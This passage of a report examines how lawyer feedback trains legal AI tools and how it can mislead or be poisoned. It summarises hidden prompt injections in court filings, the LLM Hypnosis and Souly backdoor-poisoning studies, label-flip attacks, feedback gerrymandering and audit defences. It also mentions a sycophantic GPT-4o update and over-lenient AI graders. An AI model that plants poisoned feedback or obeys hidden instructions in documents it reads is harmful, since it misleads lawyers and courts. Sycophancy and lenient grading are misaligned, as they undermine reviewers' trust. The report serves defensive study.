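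The researchers then split the raters at the median on a measure of inconsistency and simulated a developer who takes a majority vote of five raters on each request. Filtering out the less consistent raters changed the verdict on whether a request was harmful in 18.6% of cases. The less consistent raters also gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, so a larger sample would not cancel out their errors.

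A flipped label isn't necessarily more correct, since two random groups of five raters can disagree by chance, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better model. Their measure compares how widely a person's ratings vary within a topic with how widely they vary across random requests, so it can penalise someone who carefully separates mild requests from serious ones. A lawyer who scores a sound memo on indemnities at 90 and a poor one at 20 could look inconsistent on this measure while doing exactly what the vendor needs. Showing the lawyer the same memo twice, some weeks apart, would be a fairer test of consistency.

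The result matters most for legal judgments without a firm answer, such as whether a clause is reasonable or a memo is helpful, and less for facts a reviewer can look up, such as a filing deadline. But expertise doesn't guarantee consistency. In Cormack and Grossman's experiment, the archivist contradicted some of his own earlier decisions.

### Expert edits that go beyond the sources

Edits seem to be better evidence than ratings, because a professional has to stand behind the finished text. They are still an imperfect measure of the tool's correctness, because professionals often add things it had no way of knowing. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) analysed 30,000 patient encounters in which an AI product drafted notes and clinicians could edit them. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contain at least one edit that the model's inputs do not support.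 For instance, a doctor might add a test result that never reached the model.

Even if the result is true, training the model to produce the edited note from the original inputs teaches it to put a test result there, and it may make one up for the next patient.

The real edits were confidential, so Jeong and colleagues built a substitute from 5,821 hospital stays in a public database. Three small models drafted summaries of each stay. GPT-5.5 then edited the drafts to match the content and style of the summaries that clinicians had written at the time. Training on the raw edits had the following effect on each model:

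| Model | Match with clinicians' summaries (0 to 1) | Accuracy against the patient's notes (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.229 → 0.359 | 2.32 → 2.14 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.253 → 0.380 | 3.39 → 1.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.290 → 0.363 | 2.92 → 1.95 |

After training, all three models wrote more like clinicians but were less faithful to the notes. A developer who looked only at the middle column would have thought the training had worked.

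The researchers then used GPT-5.5 to find edits that the notes did not support and undo them before training. The models kept much of the improvement and mostly stayed as faithful to the notes as before. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten hospital stays. In eight, they judged the original model's summary better supported than the one from the model trained on raw edits. In nine, they judged the summary from the model trained without the unsupported edits at least as well supported as the original model's.

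Ten stays is a small sample, and the edits were simulated. For one model, the filter agreed with clinicians on only 78% of the edits they checked. Some additions may have seemed unsupported only because the database lacked notes that the clinicians had seen.

The 45% figure may not apply to legal work. When a lawyer reviews a contract, both the lawyer and the tool often have the whole document, so the lawyer may have fewer outside facts to add. But the mechanism still applies, and Jeong and colleagues name law as a natural next field to study. Suppose a lawyer learns by phone that a tenant returned the keys on 3 May and adds the date to a memo. A model trained on many such edits may start making up dates. Similarly, if lawyers often add real cases from memory that the search missed, the model may learn to cite cases it has not retrieved, which can lead to invented citations.

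Law has an advantage over medicine here. When a reviewer's edit adds a case, a developer can look it up in a public database, include its text in the training input and keep the edit. This isn't possible when the edit relies on information from a phone call.

### Rubrics, written reasons and source checks

Supporters of expert feedback can reply that vendors get poor signals because they ask for one thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a whole memo, instead of using a rubric to assess each part. For *LexRubric* (2026), a set of legal test questions, experts first agreed what each level of performance should look like. They then wrote criteria that each covered a single requirement, and three experts worked on every question independently. *PRBench* (2025), which covers law and finance, defines legal accuracy by sources anyone can check, such as statutes and case law.

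Rubrics are particularly useful for exposing omissions, because the expert who writes one must first research the question and so knows which precedent a good answer must cite. A memo that omits this precedent fails the criterion requiring it, however polished the memo looks. In the example of 1,000 answers, good rubrics could reveal many of the 45 subtle errors that reviewers had approved.

Questions from live users come without a rubric, and experts can disagree about what a rubric should include. Rubrics also may not measure quality better than comparisons do. *JudgmentBench* (2026) provides a way to test this using a public collection of legal work that experts have judged by both methods.

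Checking an answer against its source depends less on the reviewer's preferences. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) interviewed four lawyers and found that they tend to review an answer one claim at a time. Their method, based on these interviews, splits an answer into claims, marks each as correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and lists any important omissions. In one example, an answer about payment terms correctly states that a customer has 45 days to pay an invoice but omits that the supplier can suspend its services if payment is late.

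Enguehard and colleagues, who work at the contract software company Robin AI and at Amazon, report that the method helped lawyers agree with each other. They also automated the method, and its scores for relevance, which includes completeness, had a correlation of 0.37 with lawyers' scores on Robin AI's own contracts, where 1 would be a perfect match. This was higher than for any alternative they tested, but still weak. Lawyers can reasonably differ on which terms a client needs to hear about, even when the contract itself settles a point such as whether it allows 45 days.

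Written reasons are useful when staff can check them, as in the earlier example of the overruled case. Wu's experiment suggests that they can also help detect wrongly recorded labels. Where a participant's reason fitted their original answer, comparing the reason with the recorded label would have exposed the swap, even though the participant hadn't mentioned it. The same comparison could reveal that a lawyer had clicked the wrong icon.

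All three methods take more of an expert's time than a click, so vendors often have another model do the grading. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), researchers gave GPT-4o the criteria and the correct legal analysis for a Polish legal exam and asked it to grade answers written by AI. GPT-4o gave higher scores than the human examiners and overlooked many of the legal and logical weaknesses they had identified.

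GPT-4o is an old model, and results with later graders are mixed. The grader in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* matched the lawyers' consensus on 84% of queries. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, three 2026 models rated how thoroughly an analysis covered each step, and their ratings correlated with the human consensus at only 0.16 to 0.33. However, the human ratings varied little, which makes a high correlation less likely.

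Simple ratings can still help a vendor decide which answers its experts should review. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and in the example every flagged answer contained an error. A thumbs-up is much weaker evidence that an answer is correct. The vendor could send flagged answers to a specialist and treat the 950 approved ones as unchecked, instead of training on them as correct.

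## How far a few contributors can steer a model through feedback

Honest reviewers can mislead a developer by accident, but some people would gain from doing it deliberately. Data poisoning means placing inputs in training data to change how the trained model behaves. People can attempt this through a feedback channel without breaking into any system, because the developer has asked for their input.

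### Motives and access

A company that litigates the same question hundreds of times, such as an insurer or a large landlord, has a motive to steer legal research tools through feedback. If the tools described a disputed exclusion clause as usually enforceable, some opponents would settle cheaply or never sue. A competitor might want a rival's tool to perform badly or to favour its own products. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, give the example of marketing teams that want a model to praise their products and criticise other companies'. An insider might have a grievance or be working for one of these companies.

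Their access depends on the product:

| | Open product | Firm's closed product | Court system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat litigant | Can open accounts and rate answers on its own issue | Can reach it only through lawyers who use it | Can't rate answers, but can file documents that the tool reads |
| Competitor | Has the same access as any user | May get a trial account or supply data | Has little access unless it supplies the tool or its data |
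| Insider | Vendor staff and contractors can alter data or choose who rates what | Lawyers can rate and edit, and administrators can filter feedback | Judges and clerks can rate and edit, and technical staff can change settings |

How far contributors can steer a model also depends on the type of feedback they give. With ratings, they can only endorse or reject text that the model wrote, but if the vendor trains on edits, they can add their own words to the training data.

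In document review, the party with a motive to skew the classifier often trains it, because its lawyers label the training documents. *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech* (Guha, Henderson and Zambrano, 2022) describes several ways to abuse this. For example, if lawyers leave a mailing list out of the first training documents, the classifier may never learn to flag that list's emails. A litigant with an archive of past cases can also learn which kinds of document each algorithm handles badly and choose its software accordingly.

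The plaintiffs in *Winfield v. City of New York*, a housing discrimination case, complained that the city had improperly trained its classifier on which documents were relevant. The judge examined the process privately and disagreed, but ordered the city to give more details about the training. The dispute was about poor training, and the judge did not find sabotage.

Steering a model may not require false labels. In *AI Suppression*, Hartline, Shan and colleagues simulated the use of document-review tools by prosecutors, who must disclose evidence that helps the defence. The tools could either hide such evidence or help to expose it, depending partly on their configuration.

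### Documented attacks on legal AI

There appears to be no public record of anyone poisoning a legal tool through its feedback channel. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because vendors disclose little about how they use feedback and a slanted answer can look like an ordinary mistake. The attacks on legal AI that courts punished in 2026 used hidden instructions in court filings instead.

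*The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court*, an alert from the law firm Harris Beach Murtha, describes an attack in Connecticut. A plaintiff without a lawyer hid white text on a white background in a motion, instructing any AI model that read the motion to agree with it. The judge, Walter Spader, noticed odd blank spaces while reading the motion on paper. The plaintiff hid more messages after a warning, and in August Spader withdrew the plaintiff's right to file electronically.

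Brazilian courts have dealt with similar attempts. *Justiça dos EUA cita caso brasileiro sobre tentativa de manipular inteligência artificial* (Sofia, 2026) reports fines of R$84,000 for lawyers who hid instructions in a court document. In the first such case at the Supreme Court, a lawyer admitted the attempt and blamed "anguish", according to *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso de prompt* (Macia, 2026). *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection* (Maia, 2026) reports that one of the court's justices imposed a R$5,000 fine.

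These cases show that some litigants will try to manipulate a court's AI. But a hidden instruction affects a tool only while the tool is processing the document that contains it, and a judge can find the text and punish whoever filed it. Poisoned feedback could affect every user of the model's next version, and those users would have no document in which to find the manipulation.

### What one ordinary user achieved in *LLM Hypnosis*

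Hillel and colleagues, most of them at MIT, tested how far a single user could change a model. Their attacker can only ask questions and rate the model's answers, and has no access to the training data or the provider's systems.

The experiments used two openly available models with about 7 billion weights each, Zephyr-7B and Qwen 2.5-7B, and the main results are for Zephyr. The usual training set had 2,000 examples, with 200 from the attacker and the rest from a public collection of ordinary preferences. A lawyer rating ten answers every working day would produce 200 ratings in four weeks. Most of the training used KTO, a method that learns from individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

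Hillel and colleagues first measured an upper limit by letting the attacker put chosen answers straight into the training data, which ordinary users cannot do. With 10% of the 2,000 examples poisoned, the model chose the attacker's falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice trials and gave it in 93% of open-ended ones. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%, so a developer who tested only general ability would have missed the attack.

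Ordinary users had less success:

| Attacker's aim | Multiple-choice questions | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| False facts about an invented animal | Rose from 5% to 51% or 65%, depending on the variant | Failed at ordinary volumes |
| False financial news | Rose from 34% to 81% | Failed at ordinary volumes |
| Insecure computer code | Reached 53% | Reached 60% |

Each multiple-choice question had two options, so a model that guessed would choose the false one half the time. A rise from 5% to 51% means the model had become unreliable about the invented animal, not that it had firmly learned the attacker's story. On open-ended questions about facts and news, the model went back to its original answers even when up to 2,000 of 5,000 training examples were poisoned. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time.

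These results are somewhat reassuring about attempts to plant a fictitious precedent, because lawyers mostly ask open-ended questions. The result for computer code is more worrying. The model could already write both secure and insecure versions, so the attacker only had to change which one it tended to write. Contract drafting involves many similar choices, since a model can usually write both a landlord's and a tenant's version of a repair clause.

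The training method also made a large difference. With DPO, the preference-training formula given earlier, the attacker's answer appeared in only 11% of multiple-choice trials and 5% of open-ended ones. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable to those under KTO, but the DPO rates are much lower. They did not test a commercial system, which might have a larger model and filters on incoming feedback.

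The privileged result still matters for law because a lawyer who edits a draft controls the wording. If a vendor trains directly on edits, that lawyer has some of the power that Hillel and colleagues gave only to the privileged attacker. Baumgärtner and colleagues studied an attacker who could write the answers as well as label them. They added preference pairs that praised or criticised a target, such as Coca-Cola or Pfizer, to two public datasets, in amounts equal to 1% to 5% of each dataset. In 80% to 95% of comparisons, reward models trained on this data scored the planted answers above the answers people had originally preferred. But 1% of the larger dataset was 3,500 pairs, and one lawyer would have to do a lot of editing to supply that many.

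### Whether the number or the share of bad labels matters

Random labelling mistakes do little harm unless there are many of them. In Wu's experiments on mislabelled preferences, reversing 10% of the labels barely reduced a reward model's accuracy. An attacker who chooses which labels to reverse may do much harm by reversing far fewer.

Suppose a vendor has 2,000 comparisons, 40 of which concern one type of indemnity. In 30 of those 40, the lawyers preferred a cautious version to a bold one. An attacker who reverses 11 of those 30 changes only 0.55% of the data but creates a 21 to 19 majority for the bold version. If 0.55% of labels were wrong at random instead, the expected number of errors among the 40 would be 0.22. On average, random errors would shrink the lawyers' 30 to 10 majority, but they would reverse it only if they affected more than half of the labels.

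Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, provide the best evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training text, designed to make the model produce gibberish whenever it saw a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough for every size of model. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

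Those were pretraining documents, part of the text from which a model first learns language, and the attacker wrote them in full. A rating gives a user much less control. But Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights on example answers, which is closer to training on lawyers' edits. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack. Souly and colleagues did not test preference ratings, but the attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* used them, and 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones still produced the false financial news in 73% of multiple-choice trials.

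Theoretical work seems to suggest the opposite. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) cites a result by Nika and colleagues that the number of preference pairs an attacker must add grows in direct proportion to the size of the dataset. The paper's own analysis, which concerns reversed labels, suggests how both findings could be right.

Yang and colleagues study a simplified form of DPO in which a model scores each answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. Reversing one label then shifts the gradient by a fixed amount of at most $2\beta$. To make the model learn exactly the weights the attacker wants, the number of reversed labels $|\mathcal{F}|$ must satisfy

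$$|\mathcal{F}| \ge \frac{\lVert g^\dagger \rVert}{2\beta}.$$

Here $\lVert g^\dagger \rVert$ is the size of the gradient that the honest data would produce at the attacker's chosen weights. It measures how strongly honest feedback would pull the model away from those weights. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and $\lVert g^\dagger \rVert$ is 2, the attacker must reverse at least 10 labels.

The pull is a sum over all the comparisons. If ten times as many honest lawyers had judged the same kind of clause, it would be about ten times as strong, and the attacker would need at least 100 reversals. Ten times as many judgments about unrelated clauses might add almost nothing. Useful protection would therefore come from honest judgments on the point under attack, however large the rest of the dataset was. This fits the experiments, because clean text would seldom contain the trigger phrase that Souly and colleagues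 used. Hillel and colleagues also suspect that most of their ordinary feedback was unrelated to the attacker's target.

If a few contributors can steer a model through feedback, rare legal questions are the most exposed. Small firms have the most to gain from pooled feedback on an unusual indemnity clause, but because few lawyers have judged such a clause, it is also one of the easiest to poison with misleading feedback.

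*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) calculates the fewest preference labels a malicious annotator must flip to steer a model, and shows how to make existing attacks work with fewer flips. The reduction is largest when the reward model uses few features relative to the number of comparisons, because many combinations of labels then have the same effect on it.

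Both theories describe an attacker with much more access than an ordinary reviewer has. Kusaka and colleagues assume that the attacker can see the whole labelled dataset and, in their main analysis, can change the probability of each label by any amount. Yang and colleagues also require the full dataset, and note that even deciding whether a suitable set of reversals exists is computationally hard in general. An insider at a vendor might have the data, but a lawyer clicking on feedback icons would not.

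### Steering a model with honest feedback

The person who assigns items to reviewers can influence a model even if every reviewer is honest. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) calls this person the collector and names the method after gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favour one side.

Suppose one lawyer is strict about indemnities and relaxed about termination clauses, and another is the reverse. A vendor has one clause of each type to review. Both clauses pass if the vendor gives each lawyer the type they are relaxed about, and both fail if it swaps the assignments. In either case, each lawyer judges one clause honestly.

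Liu and colleagues tested this on existing records of people's judgments about the safety of chatbot responses and the hazards in road videos. The collector could use each person's past judgments but could not see the new ones before assigning items to people. Each person's workload, the number of judgments per item and the training procedure stayed the same, as did the demographic mix for the chatbot data.

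In one chatbot experiment, 104 people each judged three responses. When the collector tried to increase "unsafe" judgments, the share of new responses that the trained model flagged was 63 percentage points higher than after neutral assignments. In three other designs, the increase was between 5 and 9 points, and the 95% interval for one of them included zero. On the road videos, the collector could raise the model's average hazard rating by 3.6 points or lower it by 3.5 on a 100-point scale.

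The collector needs to know which subjects make a reviewer strict. A reviewer who is strict about everything is no more useful than any other, because their workload is fixed and their strictness affects the same number of judgments however the work is assigned. When Liu and colleagues shuffled which of people's past judgments went with which videos, the gap between the models steered up and those steered down fell from 7.0 points to about zero.

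The bias in these judgments lies in the pattern of who judged what, so an auditor needs the assignment records and the rule behind them. An auditor who checked the judgments one at a time would approve them all, because each is a truthful opinion that the reviewer would give again if asked. Counting judgments per person or per item would not help either, since the collector has kept those totals the same. In the video experiment, setting half of the assignments by a public rule that ignored past judgments cut the gap from 7.0 points to 2.8.

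When each item has only three judges, different neutral assignments of judges to items can produce different models. In one chatbot design, pairs of models trained on different assignments of this kind disagreed on an average of 13% of new responses. A legal vendor with a small panel could therefore get a skewed model without anyone intending it.

None of these data came from lawyers. The method also needs reviewers who disagree, so it would matter more for judging whether a clause is reasonable than for checking a filing deadline. It applies most directly to panels of hired experts, because someone assigns them work, which isn't true of lawyers using a tool on their own cases. But a vendor that chooses whose ratings to keep has similar power.

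### How exposed legal products are

Supporters of feedback training can fairly argue that most legal products are harder to attack than the systems in these experiments. Their users are often identifiable professionals who could lose their licences, and a vendor can close an account or sue for breach of contract. Vendors retrain models periodically, so staff have time to examine feedback before it changes any weights, and an attacker may have to wait months to find out whether the attempt worked. Vendors also combine several sources of data, including hired experts and simulated matters.

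Guha and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about document review. They consider abuse possible but preventable. Courts can punish it, and opponents can respond to it. They also collected review protocols from real cases. The protocol in the *Broiler Chicken* litigation required the parties to disclose how they had prepared the documents and to remove duplicates, which protects against some forms of poisoning.

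These protections work unevenly. Vetting keeps out strangers but doesn't stop an insider. A model trained for one firm has fewer possible attackers, but each of its lawyers may supply a larger share of the judgments on any narrow point. Mixing in data from other sources helps most when those sources cover the same point. Later training on clean data may weaken an attack, as it did in some of Souly and colleagues' experiments, but the effect was slow and varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

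Ordinary users may currently pose less risk than paid experts. Neither Harvey's Tenet nor Thomson Reuters' Thomson learns from customer data by default, so an outsider's ratings would have little or no direct route into either model. Both companies relied heavily on paid experts. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, and that researchers have studied how practical this would be much less than they have studied the poisoning of web text.

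## What a human audit of feedback can catch

A feedback audit takes place after a vendor collects feedback and before the vendor trains on it. A thorough audit would have eight steps. Developers, researchers and courts already carry out most of them, though seldom on the feedback lawyers give AI tools.

| Step | Documented practice or proposal |
|---|---|
| 1. Record where each item came from | Developers outside law have filled in trial logs |
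| 2. Limit any one contributor's weight | Proposal |
| 3. Choose a sample by risk | Proposal, though courts have ordered random samples of lawyers' coding |
| 4. Have two lawyers judge each item without seeing the original rating | Documented in tests of AI answers |
| 5. Settle disagreements | Documented in tests of AI answers |
| 6. Look for patterns across contributors and groups | Documented with paid crowd workers |
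| 7. Test the retrained model on an evaluation set | Documented at legal AI companies |
| 8. Keep the means to roll back | Documented at OpenAI, a proposal for legal vendors |

No legal vendor appears to have published an account of applying the full sequence to feedback, so the sequence as a whole is still a proposal.

### Recording provenance

An auditor needs to know who gave each piece of feedback, on what, and what happened to it. *FeedbackLogs* (Barker, Kallina and colleagues, 2023) offers a template with three parts. A starting point describes the data, the model and the performance measures before the developer consults anyone. For each consultation, a record then shows whom the developer asked and why, what those people saw and said, which changes the developer considered, and what effect each change had. A final summary describes the resulting data and model.

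In the earlier example of the overruled case, the record would identify the lawyer, the memo and the model version, and quote the comment about the 2023 decision. It would list the fixes staff considered, such as a new database link or retraining, and give the test results for the one they chose.

Records of rejected options are useful to an auditor too. In one trial log, from a project to build a chat assistant for asthma patients, a clinician supplied questions the assistant should be able to handle. The developers considered fine-tuning the model on them, but the training results were unstable, so they added the questions to the assistant's requirements instead. Without the log, an outsider might assume the model had been trained on the clinician's questions.

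Barker and colleagues interviewed three practitioners, who expected one person to be responsible for each log and thought the logs would help with audits. Two of them worried that chasing colleagues for entries would be a nuisance. The log template suits consultations with a few people better than feedback from thousands of clicks, so a legal vendor would have to fill in most fields automatically.

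It would also need extra fields, such as whether the reviewer had seen the tool's answer before forming a view, which is relevant to the feedback loops that the AI Act requires providers to reduce. Another is who assigned the item to the reviewer, since without that information an auditor could not detect the steering that Liu and colleagues achieved with honest feedback. A code can replace the reviewer's name, but a fully anonymous channel like Ironclad's would prevent any check that depends on knowing which items came from the same person.

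### Limiting one contributor's weight

A limit on each contributor's share of the whole dataset does little to stop one contributor from dominating the feedback on a narrow topic. In the earlier example, 40 of the vendor's 2,000 comparisons concerned one type of indemnity. A 10% cap would let one account supply up to 200 comparisons, so all 40 could come from that account.

A cap of 10% on each legal issue would limit that account to four of the 40 votes. If the account used all four to reverse votes for the cautious version, the majority would shrink to 26 to 14. Two accounts working together could reduce it to 22 to 18, and three could overturn it. The cap should therefore treat all accounts from one company or firm as a single contributor.

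When only two or three lawyers know anything about a rare issue, a strict cap would throw away much of their feedback. A vendor could instead hold the excess for an auditor to read.

### What a sample of 300 items finds

Suppose a vendor has collected 10,000 pieces of feedback, 50 of them malicious, and auditors read a random 300. Each malicious item has a 3% chance of being in the sample, so the chance that the sample includes at least one is

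$$1-(1-0.03)^{50} \approx 0.78.$$

If 50 of 10,000 feedback items are malicious, a random sample of 300 has about a 78% chance of including at least one, but the expected number is only $50 \times 0.03 = 1.5$. If the auditors delete only the malicious items they find, 48 or 49 will on average go into training. Reading 580 items would raise the chance of including at least one to about 95%, but the expected number would be only 2.9. To find 45 of the 50 by random sampling, the auditors would have to read about 9,000 items.

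The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every malicious rating they review. If they recognise only 60% of them, the chance of noticing at least one falls from 78% to 60%. A single false rating also looks much like a misclick.

When an auditor finds one bad item of feedback, a log of where each item came from can help staff find and remove related ones. For example, if a single account submitted 50 bad items and the auditor identifies one, staff can use the log to remove the other 49. The log helps much less if the items came from 50 accounts with nothing else in common.

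Auditors can also improve their chances of finding problems by choosing which feedback to review. *AI-Powered Annotation Pipelines for Stabilizing Large Language Models* (2025) proposes, for data labelling in general, that people review only some kinds of case, including those where an automated system is unsure or contradicts itself and those where an error could do harm. A vendor auditing legal feedback might also review feedback on rare issues, feedback from new accounts, and ratings that contradict most others on the same point.

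Software can help select which labels people should review. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) describes a method that estimates which training labels are wrong from the trained model and its labelled examples, without a set of known correct labels. It checks 5,000 examples in under half a minute on one graphics processor. The method relies on models learning patterns shared by many examples before the oddities of a few, so it may miss a mistake that many lawyers make.

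Suppose rules of this kind mark 1,000 of the 10,000 items as higher-risk. The auditors read 240 of those and 60 of the rest. How much this helps depends on where the malicious items are:

| Malicious items among the 1,000 marked | Expected in a random 300 | Expected in the risk-based 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 of the 50 | 1.5 | 9.7 |
| 5 of the 50 (no better than chance) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| None (the attacker avoids the rules) | 1.5 | 0.3 |

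In the first case, finding nine or ten malicious items would justify reading the other 760 marked ones. The auditors would then have read 1,060 items, including all 40 malicious ones in the marked group. About ten malicious items would remain in the unmarked group, almost as many as the 11 reversed labels that overturned the majority on the indemnity. The last row is a reason to keep the rules private, change them occasionally, and always draw part of the sample at random.

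### Judging items blind

The auditors should see the request, the answer and its sources, but not the original rating, the contributor's identity or the reason for selecting the item. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, reports that people tend to grade closer to a grade they have already seen. An auditor who knew that a rule had marked an item as risky might also go looking for a fault.

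Researchers who test legal AI often blind their reviewers. For *LegalScope* (2026), two practising Chinese lawyers independently scored the same 280 answers to questions from real cases, in random order and without knowing which model had written each one. The closest precedent in legal practice is the blind re-coding of documents in the *Broiler Chicken* litigation. Edits are harder to disguise than ratings because a lawyer may well recognise a colleague's style, even if staff show the original and edited versions in random order.

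A second auditor is worth the expense because individual lawyers' judgments are unreliable. Nagl describes a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. On a scale where 1 is perfectly consistent, the reliability of one professor's grades was 0.58, and that of the average of all 17 was 0.96. The usual formula for averaging graders implies that two would reach

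$$\frac{2 \times 0.58}{1 + 0.58} \approx 0.73$$

and three about 0.81, so the second grader adds more than any later one.

### What 80% agreement means

Suppose two lawyers judge 100 answers. They agree on 80, and each approves 70:

| | Lawyer B approves | Lawyer B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer A approves | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Lawyer A rejects | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

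Two people who each approved 70% of answers at random would both approve 49% and both reject 9%, and so would agree 58% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how far the lawyers improved on that:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} \approx 0.52.$$

Their agreement was therefore about halfway between chance and perfect. With only 100 answers, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.34 to 0.71.

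Kappa doesn't show that either lawyer is right, because two people can agree on a mistake. It also falls when almost every answer gets the same verdict, as in the human rights study described earlier. If each lawyer had approved 90 answers and they had still agreed on 80, chance agreement would be 82% and kappa would be −0.11. An audit should also examine rejections separately, because in the table each lawyer rejected 30 answers and the other agreed with only 20 of those rejections.

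A kappa of 0.52 would be slightly low compared with published tests. In *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), three attorneys marked AI research answers against 341 pass-or-fail criteria. Pairs of attorneys agreed on 83.4% of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.64. But the test includes only questions with answers objective enough for attorneys to agree on, and live feedback often concerns questions without such answers.

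Judging one claim at a time also helps auditors. In *VADE* (2026), human reviewers who had not seen an AI grader's verdicts agreed with it on 96.7% of individual criteria but only 81.7% of whole answers in law and finance. An answer had to meet every criterion to pass, so one disputed criterion could change the result. If auditors record which criteria they disagree on, a third person reviewing the dispute has much less to read.

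### Settling disagreements

In the example, 20 answers would go to a third lawyer. Thomson Reuters described such a system to the trade publication Artificial Lawyer (*Thomson Reuters*, 2024). Two lawyers graded each result from its legal research tools, and a more senior lawyer resolved any disagreement. Those lawyers were testing the product's answers, but an audit of user feedback would follow the same procedure.

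The third lawyer should be able to decide that both views are defensible. Thomson Reuters (2024) accepts that attorneys' opinions of the correct answer can reasonably vary. Nagl explains that German law forbids examiners from marking a defensible, well-argued solution as wrong. If a preference pair contains two defensible clauses, the vendor could leave the pair out or add the context that explains the choice, such as which side the lawyer was acting for.

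This procedure does not check the 80 answers on which the lawyers agree. Suppose each lawyer overlooks 40% of bad ratings. Both will overlook 16% if their errors are independent, but 40% if they miss the same ones, and in that case they will also agree more often. Exam boards hide scripts with known scores among the real ones to detect graders who have become too strict or too lenient. An audit could similarly include items that a statute or a later judgment has settled. It could also repeat some items to check each auditor's consistency.

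### Patterns across contributors and groups

Auditors can spot some bad feedback only by comparing contributors. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of opinion on Reddit, used paid workers to label posts as for Brexit, against it or neither. All of them had completed at least 1,000 earlier tasks with an approval rate of 98% or more, yet several were labelling posts without reading them. Eight people labelled each post, so the researchers could calculate how often each worker matched the majority of the other seven. They removed the labels of anyone who matched less than 25% of the time and had other people relabel those posts.

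A vendor should be slower to remove a lawyer's feedback for disagreeing with the majority. A tax specialist among generalists, or the only tenants' lawyer in a group that mostly acts for landlords, might disagree most of the time. A lawyer's low agreement score is a reason to read their feedback and perhaps to call them. A high score does little to rule out a careful attacker, because someone who gives 190 honest ratings and ten false ones could match the majority 95% of the time.

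Auditors can compare groups in the same way, for example by firm, practice area or the side a lawyer usually represents. Nagl reports that grades in Germany's state law exams differ by gender and by the origin of the candidate's name, which nobody could see from a single script. Such a gap doesn't prove that the graders are biased, but auditors can use it to decide where to run a better test, such as changing only the name in a set of answers and having lawyers judge them again.

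### Testing the retrained model and undoing the change

Legal AI companies already test new versions on fixed questions. *Why Legal AI Needs a New Standard* (Alexander, 2026) describes CoCoBench, a set of several hundred tasks that Thomson Reuters uses to test CoCounsel. A fixed core of tasks lets the company track performance over time. Alexander and Nodler (2025) say the company also rotates its test data. This complements the fixed tasks because new questions can expose a model that has become good only at the old ones. Harvey tests Tenet on tasks kept out of training, and Chen and colleagues used a separate set of tests to check that Thomson had retained its existing skills.

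An evaluation set for law also has to account for changes in the law. Drozdov and colleagues attach a date to questions whose answers may change and ask the model to answer as of that date. Otherwise, a new statute could make a good model look worse.

Even a large general test will probably miss a narrow slant. *Legal Research Bench* has 413 questions. If one concerned the poisoned indemnity clause and the retrained model got it wrong, the score would fall by about 0.24 percentage points, which is about a tenth of the 2.4-point standard error on the best model's score. The audit should therefore add questions on any issue where a few contributors gave most of the feedback or where the sample raised doubts.

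If a fault appears after release, the vendor needs the previous weights and a list of everything that went into the new ones. A developer can restore an earlier version within days, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update. But this also brings back any faults that the new version had fixed, and it doesn't correct the memos that lawyers have already sent. The vendor also needs a record of who used the faulty version so that it can warn them. To keep the other improvements, it would have to pay for another training run without the suspect feedback.

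### Training methods that tolerate reversed labels

Developers can also change the training method so that bad labels do less damage. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, start from the simplified form of DPO described earlier, in which reversing a label shifts the gradient by a fixed amount. The size of that shift for pair $i$ is

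$$s_i = \beta\,\lVert v_i \rVert,$$

where $v_i$ is the difference between the features of the two answers. A developer can calculate it before training and without knowing which answer is really better. If $\beta$ is 0.1, a pair of very different answers with $\lVert v_i \rVert = 1.5$ scores 0.15, and a pair of similar ones with $\lVert v_i \rVert = 0.2$ scores 0.02. Reversing the first pair would do 7.5 times as much to the gradient.

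The developer then guesses the largest number of labels, $K$, that an attacker might have reversed. One version deletes the $K$ pairs with the highest scores. A softer version keeps those pairs but gives them less weight, with the largest reductions for the highest scores. Neither version is designed to identify which labels are false.

Yang and colleagues tested both on 160,000 comparisons of Reddit posts. The table shows how far each trained model ended up from the one that ordinary DPO produces with clean data, where 0 means no difference:

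| Situation | Ordinary DPO | Delete the top 30% | Reduce their weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker reverses the 30% of labels with the highest scores | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.064 |
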